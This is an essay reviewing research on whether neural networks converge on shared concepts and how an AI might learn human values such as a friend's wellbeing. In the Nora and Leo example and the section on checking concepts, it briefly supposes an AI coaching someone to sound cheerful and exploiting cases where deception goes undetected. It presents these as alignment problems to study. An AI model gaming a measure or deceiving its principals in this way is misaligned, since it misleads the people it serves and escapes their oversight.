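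In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the positions of planets accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets and looked for the formula that best described its force predictions. The formula wasn't Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed with the sample of solar systems they used.

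These failures don't contradict the theorems, because the networks don't meet their conditions. The theorem of Richens, Abel and colleagues places no constraint on agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and Everitt's causal theorem requires low regret when the environment changes, and the taxi network didn't achieve that when streets closed. Nayebi's version limits average regret, but it constrains an agent's memory only where the tests expose a difference. If detours make up one test in a thousand, an agent can fail them all and add only 0.001 to its average regret.

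Planets are an even clearer case. Someone who knows a planet's past positions can accurately predict its later ones without calculating a force, so training a network on positions puts little pressure on it to represent force. Newton's law would help with other tasks, such as predicting what happens when a new star arrives, but the network had not been trained on them.

If this explanation is right, broader training should produce better models, and there is some evidence that it does. In the 2024 study, an Othello network trained on random games passed the tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games did not. Experts avoid most of the moves the rules allow, so their games show less of how the game works. In the taxi experiments, training on random routes also gave better results than training on the shortest ones, but still did not produce a coherent map. Broader training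 helps, but it does not guarantee that a network of limited size will find the simple description a person would choose.

Even if probes can read the board state from a network, the network may not rely on it when learning new tasks. When Vafa and colleagues gave an Othello network new tasks in 2025, it tended to confuse boards that had the same legal next moves, which are the distinctions that matter least for its original task. Information about the board can therefore be present in a network and affect its predictions of legal moves without being what the network uses to learn something else. For value learning, this later use may matter more, because people would want an AI to generalise from the concept of suffering itself rather than from cues that happened to predict their answers.

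### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

A network could have a perfect model of a game and still choose its moves without planning ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines whether networks plan by studying the one inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines this network with an explicit search through possible moves, but the researchers removed the search so that the network had to choose a move in a single pass.

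The experiment used chess puzzles with one clearly best line of play and looked at the first three moves, which were the network's move, the opponent's reply and the network's next move. Replacing the network's internal activity at one square with its activity from a slightly different position disrupted the choice of first move especially badly when the third move would land on that square. Some parts of the network also carried information from the third move's square back to the choice of first move. A simple probe predicted the third move 92% of the time.

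This is good evidence that the network takes a future move into account before it makes the present one. It doesn't show how many alternatives the network compares, and the researchers chose the puzzles because they reward looking ahead. Leela's network also learns to imitate the choices the full program makes using search, so training directly rewards it for working out in one pass what the search would have found.

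*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban from rewards alone, with no search in its training. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a maze and cannot pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. For each square, probes could read from the agent's network whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and which way. These plans formed before the agent acted and improved when it had extra time to compute. When the researchers wrote a different plan into the network, the agent often followed it.

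*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar network builds its plans. Some groups of units record whether a box at a given square should move up, down, left or right. The connections between these units extend a path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets. If a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative. The connections that extend a path encode how a push changes a box's position, so they form part of a world model that the network uses to plan.

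### Is the goal separate from the search?

The Sokoban network comes closest to the kind of agent that selection theorems are meant to predict. It represents possible futures, extends some and abandons others. But its search works only for pushing boxes around a grid, so it isn't general. Someone can change where the boxes should go by moving the marked squares in the picture, so the network in a sense takes its goal as an input. Nobody has shown that this input could specify a different sort of goal, such as keeping the boxes apart. The rule that boxes belong on marked squares seems to be built into the same connections that do the planning.

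The 2022 team had suggested encouraging a cleaner division by training an agent on many objectives that all required the same navigation skills, perhaps with a penalty on connections. They would then see whether the agent developed a separate module for the current objective. They described this as a vague idea for later. The experiment is still sensible because the Sokoban agent had only one kind of objective throughout training, so little in its training favored keeping that objective separate.

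The evidence for each structure comes from a fairly narrow set of systems and training conditions:

| Structure | Where researchers have found it | Training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Modules that match parts of a task | Small evolved networks, small trained networks and simple navigation agents | Usually a cost on connections or noise that grows with activity; changing goals have a mixed record |
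| A world model that the network uses | Othello networks, and in part a Sokoban network | Predicting legal moves, or earning rewards for solved puzzles |
| A coherent model of everything the data imply | An Othello network, but not the taxi or planetary networks | Random games, which cover far more of the rules than expert play |
| Planning | A chess network and Sokoban agents | Imitating a program that searches, or earning rewards where mistakes can be irreversible |
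| General search with a separable goal | None of these systems | Nobody has yet run the 2022 team's proposed test on them |

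## Do networks, brains and people arrive at the same concepts?

One network that tracks an Othello board is weak evidence for the universality hypothesis, because another network might use different concepts for the same game. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to compare networks, brains or people, and the results depend heavily on how they measure similarity. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Two networks' lists often differ in length, and the tenth number in one usually has nothing to do with the tenth in the other. Most studies therefore compare which inputs have similar embeddings in each network.

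### Pictures and their captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality, even when their training data and objectives differ. The name refers to Plato's idea that an ideal reality lies behind what our senses show us.

The comparison between vision networks and language models used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For a picture of a watermill, for example, the vision network's embeddings give the ten other pictures most similar to it, and the language model's embeddings give the ten other captions most similar to its caption. The score is the share of picture-caption pairs that appear on both lists, averaged over all the pictures. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

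Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision networks, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision networks with each other, and those that could handle more tasks resembled one another more closely than the weaker ones did.

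Their explanation is an informal selection argument. Each extra task rules out some representations, and a larger network is more likely to find the best of those that remain. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should stop a large one from using its spare capacity to learn an unusual representation.

They prove convergence only for an idealised world, in which a camera or a writer records each event without losing any information. One common training method teaches a network to tell observations that occur close together from ones that don't. At its optimum, the similarity between two embeddings equals, up to a constant, the *pointwise mutual information* of the two observations:

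PMI(a, b) = log ( P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) )

If mills and rivers occur together five times as often as they would by chance, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. This rate is the same whether the events are photographed or written down, so the vision network and the language model end up with the same similarities.

This proof relies mainly on the assumption that no information is lost. If none is lost, the picture and the caption each determine the event, which makes the event an exact natural latent between them. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and it is hard to imagine a picture that conveys a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues suggest that in such cases two networks will agree only as far as their inputs share information.

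### Better baselines

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why large networks are more likely to get high similarity scores by chance. First, longer embeddings raise the score expected by chance on measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities in two networks at once. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks allow 1,600, so a chance match is more likely in the deeper pair. Because larger networks are usually also more capable, both effects can look like convergence.

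Their remedy is to shuffle the captions, so that each picture goes with the wrong one, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then set a threshold that unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time, and rescale the real score:

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Gröger and colleagues applied this threshold to 204 pairs of vision and language models, counting any similarity below it as zero. When they measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured it by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the pairs matched more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian"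 hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. Shared neighbours are a local measure that ignores distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. To separate the two, they built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they find the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and the score is the share of links that appear in both networks' sets. After calibration, this score also tended to rise with the models' capability, so the convergence isn't only local.

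The trend weakened when You et al. also required the two networks to agree on the lengths of the shared roads. In their strictest setting, a road counts for almost nothing if its lengths in the two networks differ by 1%, so the loss of agreement there is unsurprising. But the trend also flattened gradually as they moved towards that setting. Networks seem to agree on which things are related, but much less on how closely.

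Shuffled captions can't reveal similarity that comes from the design of the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training and found that the untrained ones were more alike, with a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612 after training. It concludes that shared architecture accounts for a substantial part of the similarity that others attribute to learning. Two untrained networks may be alike simply because neither has done much to its input, so the result doesn't show that training drives concepts apart. But a high score for trained networks is hard to interpret without the untrained score beside it.

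### Agreement on cars but not on poses

A collection of 1,024 pictures is also sparse. The closest match to a picture of a sports car may be some other car only because the collection has nothing closer. In a collection of millions, a vision network's closest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make of car in a different pose. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement would survive in larger collections. On average, a vision network and a language model shared 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours with 1,024 items, but 0.08 with 15 million.

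That is still far above chance, but two networks with the same representation should agree at every level of detail. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models did much better on the large collections, sharing 3.5 to 6.2 neighbours out of ten. Agreement between pictures and captions held steady only when the neighbourhood was kept at 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement in earlier studies was fairly coarse.

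The captions might have left out the details. To check this, the researchers generated captions of up to 500 words for a set of labelled photographs. Agreement improved with caption length up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. At that point, agreement on the ordering of all the distances was 51–58% of the level between two good vision networks, and agreement on a measure dominated by the broadest patterns was 83–92% of that level. The researchers conclude that pictures and text lead to the same broad categories but organise the details differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well, because agreement within a single category reached 77–85% of the level between vision networks.

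The trend towards agreement may also be ending. Koepke and colleagues examined 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, those that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agreed more closely with vision models. The trend partly held for tests closer to plain text prediction.

A natural latent between a picture and its caption contains only information found in both, so the natural abstraction hypothesis does not require a vision network and a language model to agree about a pose that the caption never mentions. This explains the plateau with long captions less well, though even 500 words omit a great deal. Coarse agreement may be enough for "car", but it would not be enough for an AI to distinguish a sleeping person from an unconscious one, who may look nearly the same.

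### Translation without a dictionary

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems guarantee that a translation between two minds exists, but not that anyone could find it. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found translations between models that turn text into embeddings. Their method, vec2vec, trains on a million embeddings from each model, with no texts in common between the two sets, and learns to map both sets into a shared space and back out.

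A second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, while the translator is trained to produce embeddings that this network misclassifies as genuine. Translating an embedding into the other model's space and back must also return roughly the original, and texts that were close together must stay close. To test the translator, Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 8,192 texts and counted how often the nearest genuine embedding belonged to the right text.

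| Models | No translation | Translated, web questions and answers | Translated, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to GTE | 0% | 93% | 12% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |

GTE and Stella both derive from BERT, an earlier language model, and their embeddings already matched without translation, so the perfect scores in the first row are not evidence for the method. The scores in the other three rows are impressive for the kind of text used in training. The drop on medical records suggests that the translator had partly learned how web questions are distributed rather than how the two models' concepts correspond in general. Still, 1% is about 80 times what guessing would achieve.

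These models' concepts evidently remain feasible to translate, unlike concepts scrambled by a one-way permutation. But vec2vec translates whole embeddings, so it doesn't show that the models contain the same separate concepts. All the models also learned from text that people wrote.

A multilingual language model represents a sentence and its translation similarly, especially when the two languages are closely related, but its representations also encode which language the sentence is in. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) explains this with a hierarchy in which languages share the most abstract levels and differ in surface features such as vocabulary.

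### One task, several solutions

Researchers can avoid similarity scores altogether if they understand a network well enough to list what it computes. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, did this for small networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such group is a clock with 113 hours, on which 100 plus 20 makes 7. Networks solve this by turning each number into an angle and adding the angles. They then score every possible answer c to the sum of a and b by

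cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

This is highest when c is the right answer. The whole number k sets how far the angle turns for each hour, and any k from 1 to 112 works.

Chughtai and colleagues found a general version of this method that works for every finite group, and networks of different designs consistently learned it. For the 120 ways of rearranging five cards, the method can use six non-trivial building blocks, the equivalents of different values of k. The network they studied most closely used two of them, which explained 85% of the variation in its outputs. One records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. But networks varied in which building blocks they learned, how many, and in what order, even when they differed only in their random starting parameters.

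They call this evidence for "weak" universality, in which networks share general principles, and against a "strong" form, in which they share the same features. The result fits subclaim 1a fairly well because each network learned a subset of the same small stock. The stock is also discrete, as 1b requires. The task gives networks no reason to prefer one subset, since any single value of k is enough on the clock. However, mathematicians could list the stock for these tasks in advance, and nobody has such a list for the everyday world.

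A 2025 result is less favourable to 1b. Sparse autoencoders, which Kirchner used to split a network's activity into features, are a standard way to list a network's concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same network and data, varying only the random starting values. They then paired the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible. They counted a pair as the same feature if the two features' directions in the network's activity were within about 45 degrees of each other, both where the autoencoder reads the activity and where it reconstructs it.

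Only 30% of the features matched for the language model Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so they weren't all noise.

Both autoencoders in each pair were applied to the same network, so the differences between them show that the tool doesn't recover a unique list of features, not that different networks have different concepts. Either no such list exists, perhaps because the network stores continuous blends, or the list exists and the tool misses much of it. Paulo and Belrose lean towards the first explanation and regard the features as one useful way of dividing up the network's activity. But the overlap was greater with longer training and with an older type of autoencoder, which suggests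 that the tool is at least partly responsible.

None of these studies tests the conditions for a natural latent, mediation and redundancy, and nobody appears to have published a direct test of both in a trained network. Shared neighbours are evidence that two networks keep similar information, but not that this information accounts for everything the parts of a scene have in common. A direct test might use the left and right halves of many photographs. Researchers would look for a feature that a network can recover from either half, then estimate how much information the halves still share once the feature is known. The second step is hard because it requires a good estimate of the probabilities of entire images.

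### Brain recordings

If capable networks are converging on reality, and brains already represent it, then better networks should resemble brains more closely, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out. Yamins and colleagues found this pattern for vision in 2014. They recorded activity in the visual cortex of macaques as they looked at pictures of objects, then tried to predict the response at each recording site from a weighted sum of a network's activity. They checked the predictions on pictures they had not used to set the weights. Networks that were better at recognising objects predicted the recordings better, although nobody had trained them to imitate a brain. The best network explained roughly half of the predictable variation in the highest visual area studied.

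Testing on new pictures rules out memorisation, but a weighted sum is a more lenient standard than shared neighbours. A network can pass if the information in the monkey's neurons is present somewhere among its thousands of units, even if it organises that information differently. Gröger and colleagues cite work showing that fits with many adjustable weights can inflate the scores of networks that aren't very brain-like, and that changing the measure can change which network looks most like a brain. Object recognition may also be the easiest case, because evolution and engineers have pushed brains and networks towards the same task.

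### Words, colours and bottles

People learn new words from very few examples. Suppose a child is in a room with 100 objects, and a new word could apply to any of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of them. Each time somebody tells her whether the word applies to another object, she can rule out half of the remaining combinations, so she would have to hear about all 100 objects to be sure of the meaning. Children need far fewer examples, so they must be considering far fewer meanings. They can learn an adult's word only if the adult's meaning is among the ones they consider.

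Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, studied how people choose among the possible meanings of a new word. After seeing one Dalmatian as an example of a made-up word, people were fairly willing to apply the word to other dogs, but after seeing three Dalmatians, they mostly kept it for Dalmatians. This is sensible because if the word meant "dog" and a tenth of dogs were Dalmatians, three random examples would all be Dalmatians only one time in a thousand. So people seem to share a limited set of candidate concepts, some nested inside others. That set could come from the structure of the world or from the structure of human brains.

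Studies of colour show how hard these explanations are to separate. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 unwritten languages named 330 coloured chips. Languages differ in how many basic colour terms they have, and some use one word for both green and blue. But *Resolving the Question of Color Naming Universals* (Kay and Regier, 2003) found that the centres of the named categories cluster around similar colours across languages, much more than in randomised versions of the data. This shows convergence between cultures, but all the speakers shared human colour vision. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor, and two lights with very different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to them. An animal with different receptors could tell such lights apart and would have little reason to draw colour boundaries where people do.

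Eyesight has less influence on people's concepts of everyday objects. In *Knowing versus Naming*, Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999) showed 60 common containers, such as bottles and jars, to speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. Some participants named the containers and others sorted them by similarity. Speakers of the three languages largely agreed about which containers were alike, but they grouped them under names quite differently, so objects with one name in one language could have several in another.

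This finding also matters for the network studies, because comparing nearest neighbours measures something close to judged similarity. Two networks could match perfectly on this measure and still divide the objects into different categories. Agreement about similarity therefore supports a shared picture of the world, but gives less support to subclaim 1b.

### Chess concepts that people didn't have

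AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Chughtai and colleagues report another team's finding that it picked up many human chess concepts early in training and later reinvented much of human opening theory. This is some of the best evidence for convergence, because AlphaZero can't have inherited those concepts from human players.

AlphaZero also seems to have learned concepts that people had not. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted some of these concepts and presented them to four top grandmasters through example positions. All four improved at solving positions that illustrated the concepts.

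The grandmasters are an encouraging case for subclaim 1c, that most general-purpose minds can learn the whole stock of natural abstractions. But there were only four of them, and their better moves don't prove that they represent the concepts as AlphaZero does. The study shows that people can learn some concepts that a machine found first, but it can't measure how common unlearnable concepts are, because a concept that no grandmaster could grasp would be much harder to recognise and teach. Chess is also a simple setting, in which people and AlphaZero see the same board and have the same goal.

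### Did the networks just inherit our concepts?

People make photographs, captions and web pages, mostly about objects they notice. If two networks learn from the same human culture, their agreement may reflect that culture rather than the structure of the world. Koepke and colleagues consider broad agreement between pictures and text unsurprising because the training data overlap. Adding satellite images and medical scans would only partly help, because people designed the instruments that produce them to show what interested people. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that the available hardware favours certain designs.

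*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows that colours end up in much the same arrangement whether a model learns which colours occur together in images or which colour words occur together in text, and that both arrangements resemble human colour perception. But human vision shaped both kinds of data, which may explain some of the similarity. The text describes colours as people see them, and digital images record three colour channels because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor.

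AlphaZero is the strongest reply, though it applies only to a game that people invented. Wentworth's reply draws on physics, where the same few numbers summarise a gas for any observer. It is less clear that every observer would need those numbers. A creature the size of a few molecules that lived for a nanosecond would have no use for temperature. The gas example therefore supports convergence among minds that operate at similar scales, including any AI that works in factories, hospitals or offices.

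The objection weakens the theory more than its immediate use. Someone who wants today's language models to share human concepts may not care whether the models learned them from nature or from books. The difference would matter for an AI that learned mostly from its own experiments or from other machines. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to train networks on data that people had little part in choosing and check whether human concepts still appeared.

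### Do senses and goals choose the concepts?

The other main objection is that a concept is useful only to a mind that can detect the relevant differences and has a reason to care about them. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that shared abstractions depend on shared goals and senses as well as a shared environment. Koepke and colleagues trace this idea to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held in the 1930s that every animal lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, which consists of differences in heat for a tick and echoes for a bat.

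Redundancy partly explains how minds with different senses can share concepts. Information that is present in many places will usually be available to more than one sense. A bat and a person, for example, can both locate a wall. Huh and colleagues mention a question that William Molyneux posed in 1688, whether someone born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by looking. Studies of children who gained sight after being blind from birth suggest that they can't do so immediately but learn to quite quickly. People with different senses can share the concept of shape because it is available to both touch and sight, but colour is not available to touch. Minds with different senses will therefore share only some of their concepts, which is roughly what the redundant information hypothesis would predict.

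Shared concepts are harder to expect when the concepts depend on goals. A botanist from another planet might well sort our plants into something like species, because the members of a species have so much in common. She would have no reason to group dandelions with bindweed as "weeds", since they belong together only because gardeners don't want them. Trained networks show a similar dependence on goals. The Othello network learned the distinctions that its task rewarded, and it tended to confuse boards that had the same legal next moves.

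One reply is that capable minds pursue many goals, and most goals require much of the same knowledge. Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that do well at many tasks, and accept that a special-purpose system might rely on shortcuts. Nayebi's convergence theorem supports a similar point under stricter conditions. It shows that two agents' memories match if the agents face the same tests and remember nothing unnecessary.

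Defenders can also protect the hypothesis by appealing to 1a, which lets each mind learn its own subset of the shared stock. But if the stock had to include every concept that some creature might find useful, it would be enormous, and two minds could draw on it without having much in common. The claim is informative only if the stock is fairly small, and nobody has measured its size. Researchers could start measuring it by training agents with different rewards and sensors in the same environment, then checking how much their concepts overlap.

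The botanist would need the concept of a weed to predict what gardeners pull up. But she would have to learn it by studying gardeners, because no amount of information about the plants alone would single it out. Many of the things people value may also be categories that can be learned only by studying people, unlike species, which can be identified from the plants themselves.

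## From shared concepts to an AI that learns human values

Suppose a woman called Nora cares about the wellbeing of her friend Leo, who lives abroad and phones her every Sunday. Like "weed", "wellbeing" is a concept that an AI could learn only by studying people. Wentworth's posts contain an argument that an AI could nevertheless come to share Nora's concern, and it has five steps:

1. What Nora values is a latent in her own model of the world, not a physical state.
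2. If that latent is natural, a capable AI will have a counterpart to it.
3. A theory of abstraction lets researchers find the counterpart inside the AI and know that it matches.
4. Selection theorems tell them what form Nora's goals take and where the AI's goals sit.
5. They then direct the AI's planning at the concept they found.

The first two steps have much better support than the other three.

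### What Nora cares about

Nora wants Leo to be well, but she can only estimate whether he is. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth models people as maximising *expected* utility. An AI that tried to raise Nora's estimate could succeed without helping Leo.

Suppose Nora starts 70% confident that Leo is well. She knows that he sounds cheerful on 90% of calls when he is well and on 30% when he isn't. A cheerful call raises her confidence to 88%, and a gloomy one lowers it to 25%. The AI can find Leo a good doctor, or it can coach him to sound cheerful whatever happens. In either case, it doesn't tell Nora.

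| What the AI does | Chance that Leo is well | Nora's average confidence after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 70% |
| Finds him a doctor | 80% | 74% |
| Coaches him to sound cheerful | 70% | 88% |

If Nora ranked the AI's *actions* instead of their apparent results, she would presumably reject the coaching. But she would have to foresee what each action leads to, and some actions might not fit her world model at all. Wentworth gives the example of genetic engineering, which might not fit a premodern person's world model.

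Her behaviour also reveals too little. If Leo had vanished ten years ago, nothing she did could affect him, so no one could infer from her choices how much she hopes he is happy somewhere. De Font-Reaulx calls the task of filling such gaps the value generalisation problem.

The *pointers problem* is to work out which variables in the world, or in another mind's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes nothing corresponds to them. For example, a person may value the happiness of ghosts, but an AI can't make ghosts happy if they don't exist. An AI that adopts the person's model inherits her mistakes, but if it uses a better model, that model may not contain the things she values.

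Step 1 seems right about Leo. The formal model gives Nora a single utility function, and the work on incomplete preferences gives us reason to doubt that she has one. But the members of a committee could care about latents too.

### Would an AI have the same concept?

A simulation of every molecule in Leo's body would have the same gap as the atom-by-atom model of the miller's gear, because someone would still have to specify which patterns of molecules count as Leo being well. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (August 2020) concludes that predictive power alone doesn't give an AI a usable concept of human values.

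Wentworth points out that networks trained only for prediction often represent "tree" much more simply than the simulation does, with a single neuron or a direction in the activity of a few neurons. He thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction and the networks lack the capacity to track every leaf.

Wentworth expects "human" to be a natural abstraction just as "tree" is, and human values to be one component of it, much as branching patterns are a component of "tree". He argues that the haphazard way evolution assembled human values doesn't rule this out, because evolution assembled trees haphazardly too. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.

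He later raised this to at least 85%, but said he meant the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about. He is less sure that the values themselves are natural, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. For example, Leo's wellbeing is an input, while how Nora weighs it against his right to live as he likes is part of her values. Her neighbour may weigh the two differently.

Even the input only roughly meets the conditions for a natural latent. Leo's sleep, work and conversation each give some evidence of how he is doing, so his wellbeing is fairly redundant. But his wellbeing doesn't explain everything they share, since a new baby would disrupt both his sleep and his work even if he had never been happier.

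A commenter on *The Plan* (2025), the latest of Wentworth's yearly accounts of his strategy, objects that some concepts depend on the architecture of the mind that has them, so "love" and "humour" may be natural for people but much less so for an AI. One reply is that an AI doesn't need to feel love to model it. It has to predict people, and the behaviour of people in love is hard to predict without the concept.

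The commenter's other point is harder to answer. People's values change as they learn and reflect, and the way they change may depend on how their minds work. After years of thought, Nora might decide that a good life for Leo includes making his own mistakes. An AI that started with her present concept might develop it differently. The commenter concludes that the AI would need an indirect target, such as whatever people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. An AI is unlikely to form that concept unprompted, and the commenter doubts that anyone could make the AI plan toward it even if it did.

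Current language models provide some evidence on step 2. They describe human values well, and can explain why a friend who jokes through every call but has stopped eating may not be fine. They learned this from human writing, but that hardly matters for aligning these models. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* cites recent advances as reasons to be more optimistic than Wentworth.

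Even if a model describes wellbeing well, it may not have a single internal variable for it, and any such variable may not affect what the model does. The Othello experiments are a reason for similar caution about new tasks. The main dispute is therefore about steps 3 to 5.

### Several concepts of wellbeing

An AI that studied people closely would probably learn several concepts of wellbeing, which might include how much Leo enjoys his days, whether he is getting what he wants from life, and what his friends would say about him. This is an example of Charlie Steiner's worry that there are too many similar natural abstractions. In ordinary life these concepts mostly agree, but an AI that optimises hard for one of them will look for unusual situations, where the concepts may disagree. A drug that left Leo permanently blissful and incapable of anything else would score very well on enjoyment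 and very badly on getting what he wants from life.

This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measures once somebody optimises for it. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth replies that the law is about generalisation, not approximation. Let V be what Nora really wants for Leo, and let W be the AI's version of it. Suppose that W is within ε of V for *every* option. If the AI chooses x, the best option by its own version, and y is the best by Nora's, then

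V(x) ≥ W(x) − ε ≥ W(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε

So Nora loses at most 2ε. If the two versions never differ by more than half a point on a ten-point scale, the AI's choice is at most one point worse than the best option. The drug is dangerous because the two versions differ by nine points on it, even if they agree closely about holidays and jobs.

Wentworth thinks some definitions still work under this kind of pressure. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. If they only remove the correlation between the signal and the secret, an eavesdropper can still use subtler statistical patterns. Reducing the mutual information between the two to zero prevents any eavesdropper from learning anything about the secret from the signal.

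This shows that robust definitions are possible, but "wellbeing" may not have one, and the theory of natural latents doesn't guarantee that it does. Two minds that agree about Leo's past have no data on the drug, so their concepts of wellbeing could still disagree about it.

Another reply, from *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, is that some abstractions are more natural than others. On this view, a concept is more natural the more strongly it is favoured by methods that can learn our universe efficiently, and AI systems will mostly use the most natural version of a concept. The post tentatively suggests that the most natural version of human values would be close to the values that we would, if fully informed, be happy for a powerful system to optimise.

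That last suggestion seems optimistic. To predict what Nora will do on Sunday, an AI needs to model the values she acts on, including her impatience and her habit of believing a cheerful voice. An idealised version of her values would usually predict her behaviour less well, so a method that rewards accurate prediction is unlikely to favour it.

### Finding the concept and checking it

Even if the AI has a suitable concept of Leo's wellbeing, researchers still have to find it. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks. Researchers use one interpretability technique, ROME, to look for simple components of a network's weights that seem to correspond to particular facts or concepts, and then to edit them. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth says such techniques are not very reliable, because the components usually turn out to respond to several unrelated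 things.

He thinks this happens because researchers choose a unit that is easy to measure, such as a neuron or a direction in the network's activity, and assume the network uses it too. His slogan for this mistake is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". Paulo and Belrose found that two sparse autoencoders can produce quite different lists of features for the same network, which fits his complaint.

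Wentworth instead hopes for a "grand theorem" that would join his two programmes. With it, researchers could identify which structures in Nora's brain and in the AI both correspond to Leo's wellbeing. They could also build what he calls a pragmascope, an instrument that trains a network on an environment and then identifies the natural abstractions in that environment.

Nobody has proved it yet, and in the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth calls the question of how networks represent their environment wide open.

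Chan, Lang and Jenner are more positive about existing methods. They agree that interpretability has to connect what is inside a network to things in the world, but write in *Natural Abstractions* that researchers are already doing this. We usually know what a network's inputs mean, so we can test guesses about what its internal activity means by working out how it transforms those inputs.

The guesses that matter most here would be hard to tell apart. A direction in the network's activity might track whether Leo is well, whether he says he is, or whether Nora thinks he is, and on most Sundays all three questions have the same answer. Researchers could separate them using cases in which a friend fooled everybody and the truth came out later. But they'd have no labels for cases in which the truth never came out, and those are the ones an AI could exploit with the least risk of being caught.

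If a tool labels a direction in a network "wellbeing", researchers also need to know that the network's concept matches what they mean by the word. For this reason, Wentworth would prefer a mathematical description to a verbal label, but nobody has a mathematical description of wellbeing.

### What form do the goals take?

Step 4 has the least support. The theorems about goals don't show that selection favours a single utility function, and those about world models don't show where an agent stores its goals.

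An obvious alternative to using the theorems is to search a physical system for a part that behaves like an agent, and infer its goal from what it does. Wentworth tried a very simplified version of this on *E. coli*. He looked for a simple probabilistic model in the equations biologists had developed to describe how the bacterium steers. The results were extremely unstable because too many different models fitted the equations about equally well.

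He concluded that the search had left out some constraints. One possible missing constraint is that an agent's world model contains variables that correspond to real things around it, which is the pointers problem again. If we require any model of Nora to include a variable for the actual Leo, we can rule out many strange accounts of what she wants. This would help, but it would make step 4 depend on step 3.

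Nora can also be wrong about her own goals. Wentworth describes people who say for years that they love something and later realise it makes them miserable. Suppose Nora tells the AI she enjoys being the friend everyone leans on, when it actually makes her unhappy. If she rewards the AI for finding her more people to look after, it will learn to make her unhappy. More feedback from her won't correct this, because she hasn't noticed the problem.

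By 2023 Wentworth had come to think that singular learning theory had the right conceptual picture for this part of the programme. The theory relates what a network learns to the geometry of its parameter space. A commenter on the 2025 update objected that the standard theory describes an idealised learner that considers every possible parameter setting, while real training moves in small steps from the current setting.

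### Redirecting the search

Researchers may not need a full theory of goals to change what an AI does. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposed to "just retarget the search". Researchers would find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to pursue and the process it uses to search for plans, then connect the two so that the AI searches for plans to achieve that goal.

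This is appealing because the designers would set the objective by hand, which would eliminate the problem of *inner alignment*, getting an AI to pursue the objective its designers intended in training. They would still have to choose a good objective, a problem called *outer alignment*.

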